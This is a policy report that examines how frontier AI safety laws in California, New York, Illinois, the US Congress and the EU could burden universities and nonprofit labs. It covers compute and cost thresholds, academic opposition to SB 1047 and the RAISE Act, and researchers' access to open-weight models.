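# Compliance burdens of frontier AI safety obligations on universities and nonprofit labs

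## Academic developers and the laws on frontier AI

Frontier AI safety laws place duties on whoever trains the most powerful general-purpose AI models. Three US states have enacted such laws since September 2025, the European Union has a broader act with comparable duties, and a bill in the US Congress would set a single national standard. Developers must guard their models against theft, publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, in some places, pay an outside party to check their compliance.

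Legislators had large companies in mind. Scott Franklin, one of the congressmen behind the federal bill, described it as "focusing only on the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Yet the legal definitions depend on what a body has trained, and hardly at all on what sort of body it is. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), a frontier developer is a "person", and a person can be an individual, a company, an association or any other nongovernmental organisation. A private university or a charity that trained a large enough model would fit that description, unless an exemption took it out again. (A state university is a harder case, since it is arguably part of government.)

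Two groups of academics have a stake in these laws. A few work, or might one day work, at institutions that train very large models. Many more never will, but they do research on models made by companies that the laws cover.

### Compute, weights and release

A frontier AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets the weights. The computer feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

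Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process, often written in FLOP, for floating-point operations. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations for every weight and every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, produce the guess, and roughly four more work out the corrections. A model with a trillion weights and a training text of about 17 trillion tokens would thus need

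6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26 operations.

In every American law and bill discussed here, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, though some texts add further conditions. A frontier developer is a person or body that has trained such a model or, in some laws, has begun to. In this report, a threshold is any such number, whether it counts operations or dollars, and a covered body is one that a law's duties apply to. The EU act sets its own compute threshold.

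Under California's SB 53, the compute total includes the first training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer carries out (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). New York's statute has the same wording.

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and alter it. At two bytes per weight, the trillion-weight model above takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone could steal a model that took months to train by copying a file, which is why the security duties focus so heavily on weights.

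A developer can keep a model's weights on its own machines and let people query the model through a website or programming interface, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, as an open-weight model. Publication is hard to undo because the developer cannot recall the copies. Both routes count as deployment under the California and New York statutes, where the term covers letting any outsider use, copy or change the model or build it into other software. The statutes exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a company can invite a university team to test an unreleased system without triggering the duties that come with deployment.

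A research group's legal position depends heavily on what it does with a model. Training from scratch starts with random weights and uses by far the most compute. Fine-tuning starts with weights that someone else has trained and usually takes a tiny fraction of the original compute. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". A Stanford group made the chatbot Alpaca this way in 2023, from weights that Meta had released to researchers. Other groups only study models, either by running tests through a company's interface or by examining published weights to see how the model arrives at its answers. They train nothing that they intend to release.

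A group that only studies models is not a frontier developer under any of the American definitions, which all require having trained one. A group that trains a model from scratch can add up the computing operations it used and compare the total with the 10^26 threshold. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it is unclear whether a group that makes a small change to a company's enormous model should also count the company's operations.

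### The bodies at issue

The typical academic developer is a professor or two and their students, working with whatever computing time they can borrow or rent. Very large training runs are far beyond this scale. Universities could carry out larger training runs by pooling their machines, and New York has created a way for them to do so. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 361 New York state empire artificial intelligence research program* (2024), a not-for-profit corporation called the Empire AI consortium builds and manages a state-owned computing facility at the University at Buffalo.

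California has a similar plan at an earlier stage. SB 53 provides for a 14-member group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would be housed within the University of California if possible. Four seats are for representatives of universities, other research institutions and national laboratories. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the act takes effect only once the legislature funds it.

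Shared facilities seem the most likely way for American academics to reach frontier scale, if they ever do. They also make it unclear who the developer is. If researchers from one university train a model on machines that a separate corporation manages, the person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" the model might be the university, the corporation or both. New York has avoided this problem for its own consortium by exempting it by name.

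Nonprofit labs are research organisations outside universities that train models without seeking a profit. The best-known American example is the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, founded in 2014 by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. It has published its OLMo language models along with their training data and code, which most companies do not release. A lab like this can resemble a university department in its staff and aims, but New York's exemption covers accredited colleges and universities, not nonprofit labs.

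Some governments also fund institutes that train models, such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in Spain and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. American state laws may apply to these institutes too. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that California's SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California, whereas New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

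### The laws and bills

| Law or bill | Place | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California | Legislature passed it in August 2024 | Governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| SB 53 | California | Became law on 29 September 2025 | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Became law on 19 December 2025; amendment in March 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Became law on 6 July 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
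| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | United States | Introduction in the House on 23 July 2026 | Still a bill; no House floor vote by 17 September 2026 |
| AI Act | European Union | In force since August 2024 | Duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 |

SB 1047 never became law, but it was the most demanding of the state measures, and most of the argument about universities started with it. Before training a model, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

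In vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might turn out just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He did not cite any burden on universities. A law that followed his reasoning about smaller models and applied regardless of size would be more likely than SB 1047 to cover universities.

SB 53, which became law in California exactly a year after the veto, is less demanding. It relies mainly on publication and requires neither an outside audit nor a shutdown capability. In its findings, the legislature lists "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" as an aim, but adds that models developed behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be needed.

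New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025 (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). Three months later Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment, as MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026) reported on 27 March. The amendment brought the act's definitions into line with California's, but commentary on the act may still describe the earlier version. In July 2026, the law firm Skadden's memorandum *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) still gave New York's superseded tests.

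Illinois's law follows the same template but adds an annual independent audit for the largest developers, which neither California nor New York requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three statutes together form a de facto national standard because frontier developers will operate in all three states anyway. That seems right for companies that sell across the country, but a university that trains a model on its own campus and shares it with a few colleagues might be subject to only one state's law.

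The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this with federal law. It would impose tiers of duties, with heavier duties for larger developers. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the act would stop states from imposing new duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets of this preemption clause. If the clause displaces them, New York's exemption for universities would lose most of its value, because the duties would then come from federal law.

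None of this is imminent. In early September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that has not passed both chambers lapses when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

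Unlike the American laws, the EU act regulates AI across the whole economy, from hiring software to medical devices. Only its chapter on general-purpose models overlaps with those laws.

### Four kinds of duty, two kinds of burden

The duties in these texts fall into four kinds. Security duties require a developer to protect model weights from theft and tampering. Audit duties require it to pay an independent party to check whether it is complying. Reporting duties require it to publish documents about its models and how it handles risk, and to tell the authorities about serious incidents. Liability duties expose it to penalties or damages when something goes wrong, a risk it may want to insure against.

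The American laws reserve the heavier of the four duties for large frontier developers, meaning those that also meet a revenue or spending threshold. The main one is to publish a frontier AI framework, which sets out how the developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk.

The direct burden is the cost of compliance for an institution that the laws cover. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no exemption for academic institutions. If several private universities in California jointly trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and put the weights online, they would have to publish at least a transparency report on the model, with a way for the public to contact them. They would also have to report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Someone would have to write the report, answer the messages and watch for incidents. Much of the cost of this work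 stays about the same however small the developer or its model is, so it is a heavier burden for a research group than for a company with a compliance department.

The indirect burden falls on researchers whom the laws do not cover, when covered developers change what they release or share. SB 1047, for example, would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative of it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as a mass-casualty attack. Derivatives included unmodified copies and some fine-tuned versions, whether held by the developer or by others. A cautious company might therefore have withheld weights that it would otherwise have published. A university group that had planned to fine-tune those weights would then have been unable to do so, even though it had no duties under the bill.

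Evidence about this second burden is much harder to find. An auditor can quote a price, but nobody can put one on a model that a company decided not to release, and the company may have had commercial reasons unrelated to the law. Claims about indirect burden therefore tend to be predictions. An opinion piece, amNewYork's *AI research and investment face regulatory headwinds if RAISE Act becomes law*, warned that the act could disrupt how academic institutions work with industry partners. The warning concerned the bill before its amendment, so it is weak evidence about the law that takes effect in January 2027.

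The laws may also benefit outside researchers, because the transparency reports and safety frameworks that companies must publish give them information about closed models that they might otherwise never see.

The two burdens also call for different remedies. An exemption for universities removes the direct burden from the institutions it names, but does not help a doctoral student whose project depends on a company's open weights. Raising a threshold relieves both burdens for every model that falls below the new threshold, but leaves those models outside the law, no matter who made them.

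## What faculty and universities objected to, from SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

Academic opposition to these laws took shape in the summer of 2024, while California's Assembly was considering SB 1047. The bill, written by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, had already passed the Senate 32 to 1. Critics at several universities didn't separate the direct burden from the indirect one, and the bill's supporters mostly addressed the direct one, so the two sides were often arguing about different things.

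### Who spoke, and for whom

The best-known critic was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-directs Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…*, published in Fortune on 6 August 2024, she argued that SB 1047 would make developers defensive by holding a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse. She also argued that programmers would hesitate to build on models that someone might shut down, and she predicted a "death knell" for academic AI as students lost the open-weight models they learn from.

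Li also had a commercial stake in AI. TIME reported that her new start-up, worth $1 billion, had received funding from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning hard against the bill. She did not mention the company in the article.

In the same week, researchers at nine universities opposed the bill in a joint statement. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which led a business coalition against SB 1047, published a summary of it. Faculty, postdocs and graduate students signed from seven University of California campuses: Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles, Riverside, San Diego, Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz. The signatories from Stanford and the University of Southern California were all postdocs and graduate students. CalChamber did not give the number of signatories, so it is hard to tell whether the statement had broad support or came from a few laboratories.

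The signatories expected the bill to hurt research by discouraging open-source releases. They considered AI risk forecasting unscientific and the bill's "near-term carve outs for open-weight models" insufficient. In CalChamber's account, they objected that other people would stop releasing models, and did not claim that they would have to comply with the bill themselves.

Researchers at Caltech wrote their own letter. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) quotes them on how confident a developer would need to be before releasing a model. They thought it "virtually impossible" to rule out catastrophic harm from every possible use.

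After the legislature passed the bill, the campaign turned to the governor. Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia and colleagues' *Open Letter* (2024) asked him to veto it. Three Berkeley computer scientists head the list of signatures, which eventually reached 228 names, a few of them listed twice. Only about twenty signatories gave a university as their affiliation, and most of the rest worked for companies or investment firms. The letter is short and mainly about open-source development, investment and small businesses.

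Some signatories made the academic argument in comments they added. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley wrote that the bill would kill open-source model development, which he considered essential for research, including AI safety research. Surya Ganguli of Stanford asked the governor to regulate uses of AI instead, so that people would not be afraid to release models.

Each signatory gave a single affiliation, which hid some interests. Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia signed as Berkeley professors but had co-founded Databricks, a software company that had released an open-weight model that spring. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, signed as a professor at New York University.

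Universities themselves mostly stayed out of the debate over the bill. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed the bill's registered supporters and opponents. The opponents were nearly all trade associations, and none were universities. Chapman University, a private university in Southern California, was among the supporters, as were AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT.

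Eminent professors also supported the bill. In their 7 August *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard. Stuart Russell and Stoica, who took opposite sides, are both computer scientists at Berkeley.

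Two academics replied to Li by name. Bengio did so in Fortune, which disclosed that Wiener's office had facilitated the article. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, published an open letter to her and signed it as author of the book *Taming Silicon Valley*. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic gave it measured support after the legislature adopted some of the company's amendments.

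### Whether the bill would bind academics

The critics made three claims that need separate answers. They said the bill would bind academics as soon as it took effect, that it would bind them later, once public money let them train larger models, and that it would burden them indirectly by depriving them of open-weight models.

The bill made no exception for universities, but it would not bind academics at once. It applied only to models that passed the compute threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, and academics had nothing close to that. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told TIME that no system then in existence would qualify. The committee's staff estimated that even the most advanced models had used only about a tenth of the compute needed to qualify.

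The worry had been more reasonable in the spring. *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 20 May 2024) described the bill as covering models trained with 10^26 operations "or those with similar capabilities". Under that capability test, a university could in principle have been covered for training a small, efficient model that matched a much larger one. Wiener acknowledged good-faith concerns about the burden on academic researchers and promised to look for changes. By the committee's hearing on 18 June, the bill had a minimum training cost and no capability test.

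The bill might also have applied to universities as operators of computing clusters. Operators of large clusters would have had to check the identity and purpose of any customer who bought enough computing time to train a covered model. However, this requirement applied only to clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second, which would have taken tens of thousands of the best AI chips then on sale. The committee's version also let operators offer academic institutions free or discounted computing time.

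By August, the claim that the bill would immediately bind academics was wrong, but it persisted. William Wang, who holds a chair in AI at UC Santa Barbara, told the governor in a comment on the veto letter that the bill would divert resources from core academic programmes at UC campuses, but did not explain how. Brookings considers the idea that the bill applied directly to small businesses, start-ups and academics perhaps the most widespread misrepresentation, and cites Li's remark about "budding coders and entrepreneurs" as an example. Marcus made the same point to Li, arguing that a company that can pay for a $100 million training run is not "little tech".

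That reply is fair to the remark but not to Li's whole argument. She wrote in the same article that academic models fell below the threshold. She argued, roughly, that governments should invest far more in public-sector AI. If they did, she reasoned, academics would train models above the threshold, and the bill would then cover those academics and harm their research.

The reasoning is coherent, but two of its steps are weaker than they appear. Funding would have to grow enormously, since a university would have to spend more than $100 million on computing for a single model to be covered. Falling prices would not bring universities under the bill, because $100 million would buy more computing and a university could train ever larger models without being covered. The committee's amendments let a new state body revise the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change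 the dollar figure, apart from adjustments for inflation.

The second is the harm to research. Li did not say which duty would hurt a university with so much money to spend, or why the public should worry less about a dangerous model because a university had trained it. Marcus told her he did not understand what would justify an exemption when the harm was mass casualties or a large-scale cyberattack.

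SB 1047 would also have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster later included in SB 53. Wiener presented it as a way to bring academics back into a field that had become too expensive for them. Li called for more public investment in AI but did not mention CalCompute. It was probably the part of the bill most relevant to her concerns, although the bill did not guarantee any particular level of funding.

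### The argument from open weights

The claim about open weights is more serious, because it does not depend on whether academics are covered. It can be set out in four steps:

1. Academic research on large models depends on weights that companies publish.
2. SB 1047 would make it impossible, or legally dangerous, to publish the weights of a covered model.
3. Companies would therefore keep those weights to themselves.
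4. No other supplier would fill the gap.

The dependence is real in at least some fields. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its answers, have to see and alter its weights, and a company's interface normally shows only the output. In June 2024, the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) argued that open-source AI had been essential to interpretability and safety research, and that the bill could therefore undermine the work its supporters wanted. Gonzalez's comment on the veto letter makes the same argument in one sentence.

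Most of the published replies do not address this. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million, but they were answering the charge that it would drive start-ups out of California. The dispute was over the second step, which opponents based on the duty to be able to shut a model down and on liability for what other people did with it.

Both provisions changed while the argument was going on, which explains some of the confusion.

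| | Before the June amendments | After the June amendments | After the August amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown | Ability to stop the model and all copies and derivatives on machines that the developer or a cluster operator controls, with an exception for some standard licences | Ability to stop training, "a covered model", and any derivatives that the developer controls | The same, but the covered model itself counts only if the developer controls it |
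| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that the model lacks hazardous capabilities | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent such risks |

Wiener wrote in May that the shutdown duty ended once a developer had released a model's weights. The text at that point was less clear than he suggested. The duty extended to machines held by cluster operators, so it might have covered a copy that a university group was running on rented cloud computers. An exception for access under standard licences probably excluded such copies, but the California Chamber of Commerce complained to the committee, with some justification, that the exception was hard to interpret.

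The June amendments dropped the reference to cluster operators from the definition and limited the shutdown duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the duty no longer seemed to cover copies outside a developer's control. Developers could also put the off switch in the hardware that ran the model instead of in the model itself. The committee's staff assured the open-source community that the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch".

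The new definition also listed "a covered model" on a separate line, without the words about control. Li's article appeared nearly seven weeks later. Marcus replied that, as he understood the latest version, the duty no longer applied once a model left the developer's control. Bengio (2024) gave the same reply in *Yoshua Bengio: California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. Brookings is more careful and treats Li's claim as ambiguous because of that separate line. The August amendments added the missing words, so the shutdown objection no longer had a basis for any copy on a university's own machines.

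The change in the standard of care is harder to assess. The bill had never required developers to prove a model safe in every possible use, which the Caltech researchers rightly said was impossible. According to Brookings, the version they were responding to stated that "reasonable assurance" did not mean full or practical certainty. The August amendments replaced this standard with "reasonable care", which has hundreds of years of legal precedent. Brookings expected the change to make developers somewhat less rigorous and the law more predictable. The amendments also prevented the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices before any harm had happened or was imminent.

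### What the amendments left standing

The objection about liability still applied to the final bill, which kept its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including harm through their derivatives.

The committee's staff had described the problem in June. Under the bill as then written, the original developer stayed responsible for a fine-tuned copy until someone had used a very large amount of additional computing to modify it. Yet very little fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. The staff cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. They also cited OpenAI's guidance that fine-tuning starts to have an effect after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that training data. The staff wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety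 across such a range of possible changes. Their amendment let regulators adjust the computing threshold later but did not remove the problem.

A company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, but it loses that control if it publishes them. According to Brookings, a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

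Supporters replied that the bill added little to existing law. Wiener pointed out that California already required everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property, and that anyone harmed by a model could already sue. Brookings likewise argues that the bill mattered for open releases only to the extent that ordinary liability law did not already set a similar standard. This is a good answer to anyone who thought developers had no liability before, but it is less convincing as a claim that nothing would change, because the bill would have given the attorney general a specific statute to enforce that expressly covered derivatives. A company's lawyers would surely have considered that when advising on a release.

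Bengio acknowledged that for open-source models much more advanced than those of 2024, compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise". He thought this was right because nobody can recall a model after its release. He gave the example of an open-source model that people were already using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse images.

Opponents kept objecting after the August amendments. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), a group of organisations accepted that the amendments were in good faith but said the bill still regulated model development when it should have regulated misuse. The technology trade association CCIA (2024) circulated a coalition letter on 23 August that listed researchers among those who would suffer downstream effects. House Science Committee Democrats published a letter to the Assembly's speaker defending openness as a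 source of competition and warning of a push towards closed models.

So the bill's supporters never fully answered the liability objection, but it was much narrower than a "death knell". It concerned only models larger than any that existed, and among those only the ones dangerous enough that a court might find their release careless. A student studying the open-weight models of 2024 would have lost nothing. The nine-university statement's complaint about "near-term" carve-outs suggests that its signatories recognised this and were thinking of the models researchers would want to study a few years later.

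### Open weights since 2024

Those years have partly passed, but they have not provided a clean test. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so it never affected anyone's decisions as law, and the statutes that followed lack the provisions critics feared most. SB 53 has no shutdown duty and no ban on releasing risky models. Even if open-weight models have flourished under SB 53, they might not have under SB 1047.

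Researchers can download many capable open-weight models. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best of these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference in capability was about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on tests with private questions and four to six months on tests with public ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, since public questions can end up in a model's training data and inflate its score. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

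Many of the suppliers are Chinese. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) reviewed ten model designs from January and February 2026, including some from the Chinese firms MiniMax, Alibaba and Ant Group. Ant Group published two models with a trillion weights each. Cohere in Canada contributed a small multilingual model, and Arcee AI, a little-known American start-up, released one with 400 billion weights. In March Raschka added two models from Sarvam, an Indian company.

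A list of released models is only indirect evidence of which ones researchers use. Interconnects, a newsletter by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, described the open-model market of 2025 as far more crowded than the closed one, with adoption concentrated on a few models. A few companies' decisions may therefore matter a great deal to academics, even when dozens of others are releasing weights.

Many of these models may not be subject to the state laws. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 400 billion weights would pass the threshold of 10^26 operations only after training on about 42 trillion tokens. Many recent designs use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so they would need even more tokens to reach it. If a model is well below the threshold, the frontier laws cannot be why its developer released or withheld it.

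Commercial reasons for closing models are easier to find. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Training costs money, and only real revenue attracts the investment to pay for more of it. A company that gives its weights away has to earn money in other ways, perhaps by selling computing or support. If those stop bringing in enough, the company has a strong reason to close its next model, regardless of what California's legislature does.

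Laws can also reduce researchers' access to model weights. Meta did not license the multimodal Llama models it released in 2024 and 2025 to individuals or companies based in the European Union, where it had complained about regulatory uncertainty. A similar exclusion for California or New York would be strong evidence that a state law was reducing researchers' access. It has not been established whether SB 53 or the RAISE Act has led any developer to withhold weights. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027, and companies seldom explain why they decide against a release.

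The political argument has meanwhile moved on to outright bans. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the two companies both oppose such bans, despite having very different stakes in the question. Slater's *Supporting Openness & Safety* (2026) describes a letter in favour of open-weight models that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed over the summer. It also reports that open-source developers have persuaded California legislators to amend recent bills that assumed a single company would control a model after release. A blanket ban would damage academic research far more than anything in the frontier AI laws already enacted.

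### The campaign against the RAISE Act

Much of this argument recurred in New York in 2025. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June forbade developers to release a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was close to the rule that had been so contentious in California.

On 10 June the AI Alliance (2025), an association of technology companies, universities and other bodies, wrote to the leaders of both houses to oppose the RAISE Act, as it had opposed SB 1047. It argued that developers of open models could not foresee or prevent what others would do with them, and that the bill would probably amount to a "de facto ban" on releasing large open-source models in New York. It also predicted that providers of free models would forbid New York companies to use them, forcing those companies to pay for alternatives or use inferior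 ones.

This is the same argument made about open weights, applied to different groups. The association wrote on behalf of "academic experts" among others, but it expected start-ups and New York businesses to lose access and did not describe any loss to university research.

On 23 November the AI Alliance began an advertising campaign warning that the RAISE Act would "stifle job growth" and slow down an industry with 400,000 high-tech jobs in New York. Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article for The Verge, used Meta's public ad archive to estimate that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people.

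Governor Hochul signed the act on 19 December, after a rewrite that removed the ban on risky releases, reduced the fines and gave developers more time to report incidents. Field presents the AI Alliance as part of the push that weakened the act, but $25,000 of advertising probably did not make much difference. Better-funded opponents included Leading the Future, a political spending group backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which ran advertisements against Alex Bores, the Assembly member who co-sponsored the act.

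The AI Alliance's corporate members include Meta, IBM, Intel and Databricks. Field found that its members also include New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State, Notre Dame, and the engineering schools of Penn and Yale. The Verge asked all the universities whether they knew they had been part of an advertising campaign against the act. Only Northeastern responded, and it had not commented by the time the article appeared.

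This silence does not establish that the universities agreed with the advertisements, since a university might well join the AI Alliance for its technical projects, such as a catalogue of trustworthy datasets. Two of the listed members are engineering schools, which suggests that individual schools or departments made some of the decisions to join. But the universities did not publicly distance themselves from the campaign, and legislators who saw their names on the membership list could easily have assumed they opposed the act.

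Field mentions several ties between these universities and AI companies. Northeastern has an agreement with Anthropic that gives 50,000 students, faculty and staff access to its Claude models, and Dartmouth announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. Anthropic has also funded programmes at Carnegie Mellon, and a professor there sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI paid for a journalism ethics initiative at New York University in 2023. These ties do not explain the campaign very well, because neither company is among the AI Alliance members Field names, and Anthropic had given measured support to SB 1047, a stricter bill than the one Hochul signed.

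## How thresholds of compute, cost, revenue and spending decide who is covered

Two thresholds, 10^26 operations of training compute and $100 million in training costs, determined whether SB 1047 would have covered the well-funded universities that Fei-Fei Li had in mind. California's SB 53 kept the compute threshold but replaced the cost threshold with one of $500 million in annual revenue, a measure that suits companies much better than universities. The federal bill also includes a threshold for AI spending, and the European Union's compute threshold is one-tenth of California's.

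Li contributed to the rethinking between the two Californian bills. After vetoing the first, Governor Newsom asked her and two others to lead a study of how the state should regulate frontier AI. The resulting report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), distinguishes four kinds of threshold, based on the developer (its revenue or staff), the money or compute used to make the model, what the model can do in tests, and how widely people use it. It compares them on how early a developer can tell whether it is covered, how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether an outsider can check it. Early notice matters a great deal to academics, because a grant usually fixes the budget before the work begins.

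### Compute

Suppose several universities together train a model with 100 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens. The usual estimate, 6 × weights × training tokens, gives:

6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That total is about an eighth of the American threshold but slightly above the European one. The calculation includes only the weights that the model uses for each token. A model with a trillion weights that uses 30 billion for each token would need 3.6 × 10^24 operations for the same text, less than a third as many, although its file would be ten times larger.

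The formula leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many trial answers and the training program makes the better ones more likely. SB 53 counts the compute for this stage too. Writing the trial answers takes roughly two operations per weight per token, and a long run can produce an enormous number of tokens. The statute presumably includes those operations, but the text in AGORA is unclear on this. The question would matter only to a developer already close to the compute threshold.

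A compute threshold is easier to apply in advance than one based on cost, revenue or spending. A developer has to estimate compute anyway to book the machines, and whoever operates them can check the figure. SB 53 applies once a person starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations, so a university would know before the run began whether the law would cover it.

The test applies to each model separately, so a laboratory could train twenty models with 5 × 10^25 operations each, 10^27 in all, without becoming a frontier developer. The definition does not mention failed runs or preliminary experiments, and it does not count the compute a model uses to answer questions. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer usually reduces the training compute needed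 for the same ability by about 99%. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations could match one trained with 10^26 if the user accepted slower, more expensive answers.

Bommasani and colleagues also argue that compute is a weak guide to risk because it does not reflect how a developer distributes a model or who adopts it. They conclude that if lawmakers use compute at all, it works best as an easily applied first filter to identify developers who may deserve a closer look. SB 53 does not really follow this advice. Any developer of a general-purpose model that passes the filter has duties at once, and only its revenue determines whether it has more.

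### Cost

SB 1047 went through three definitions of which models it covered in four months. The capability test of May 2024 compared a model's performance on common benchmarks with what a model trained using 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. Because the reference year was fixed, the bill would have applied to smaller and smaller projects as training methods improved.

The June version, set out in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), replaced the capability test with the joint test of 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. The developer would make its own reasonable assessment of the cost, using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A university therefore could not have avoided coverage by using donated or subsidised machines.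 Salaries and data did not count toward the $100 million.

Under the June version, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model. The August version added that this fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million to count.

The two halves of the joint test are linked by the price of computing:

cost = price per chip-hour × operations ÷ (3,600 × share of peak speed achieved × peak operations per second).

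Many developers were using Nvidia's H100 chip when the legislature debated the bill. Its peak is about 10^15 operations a second at the precision then usual for training. At 40% of that peak, a plausible figure for a large run, one chip performs about 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for nearly ten months. The run costs about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour, and less than $100 million if the price is below about $1.43.

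| Price per H100-hour | Cheapest covered run, compute test alone | Cheapest covered run, compute and $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $280 million | $280 million |
| $2.00 | $140 million | $140 million |
| $1.43 | $100 million | $100 million |
| $0.50 | $35 million | $100 million, which buys 2.9 × 10^26 operations |
| $0.20 | $14 million | $100 million, which buys 7.1 × 10^26 operations |

Above a price of $1.43, the $100 million threshold makes no difference, because any run that passes the compute threshold already costs more than that. Below that price, the budget needed to become a frontier developer stays at $100 million under the joint test, but under a compute test alone it keeps falling with the price, so developers with less money can reach it.

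A newer chip that does four times as much work for the same rent has the same effect as cutting the rent from $2 to 50 cents. Training at lower precision also helps, since the H100 performs roughly twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones each second, and the statutes count all operations alike.

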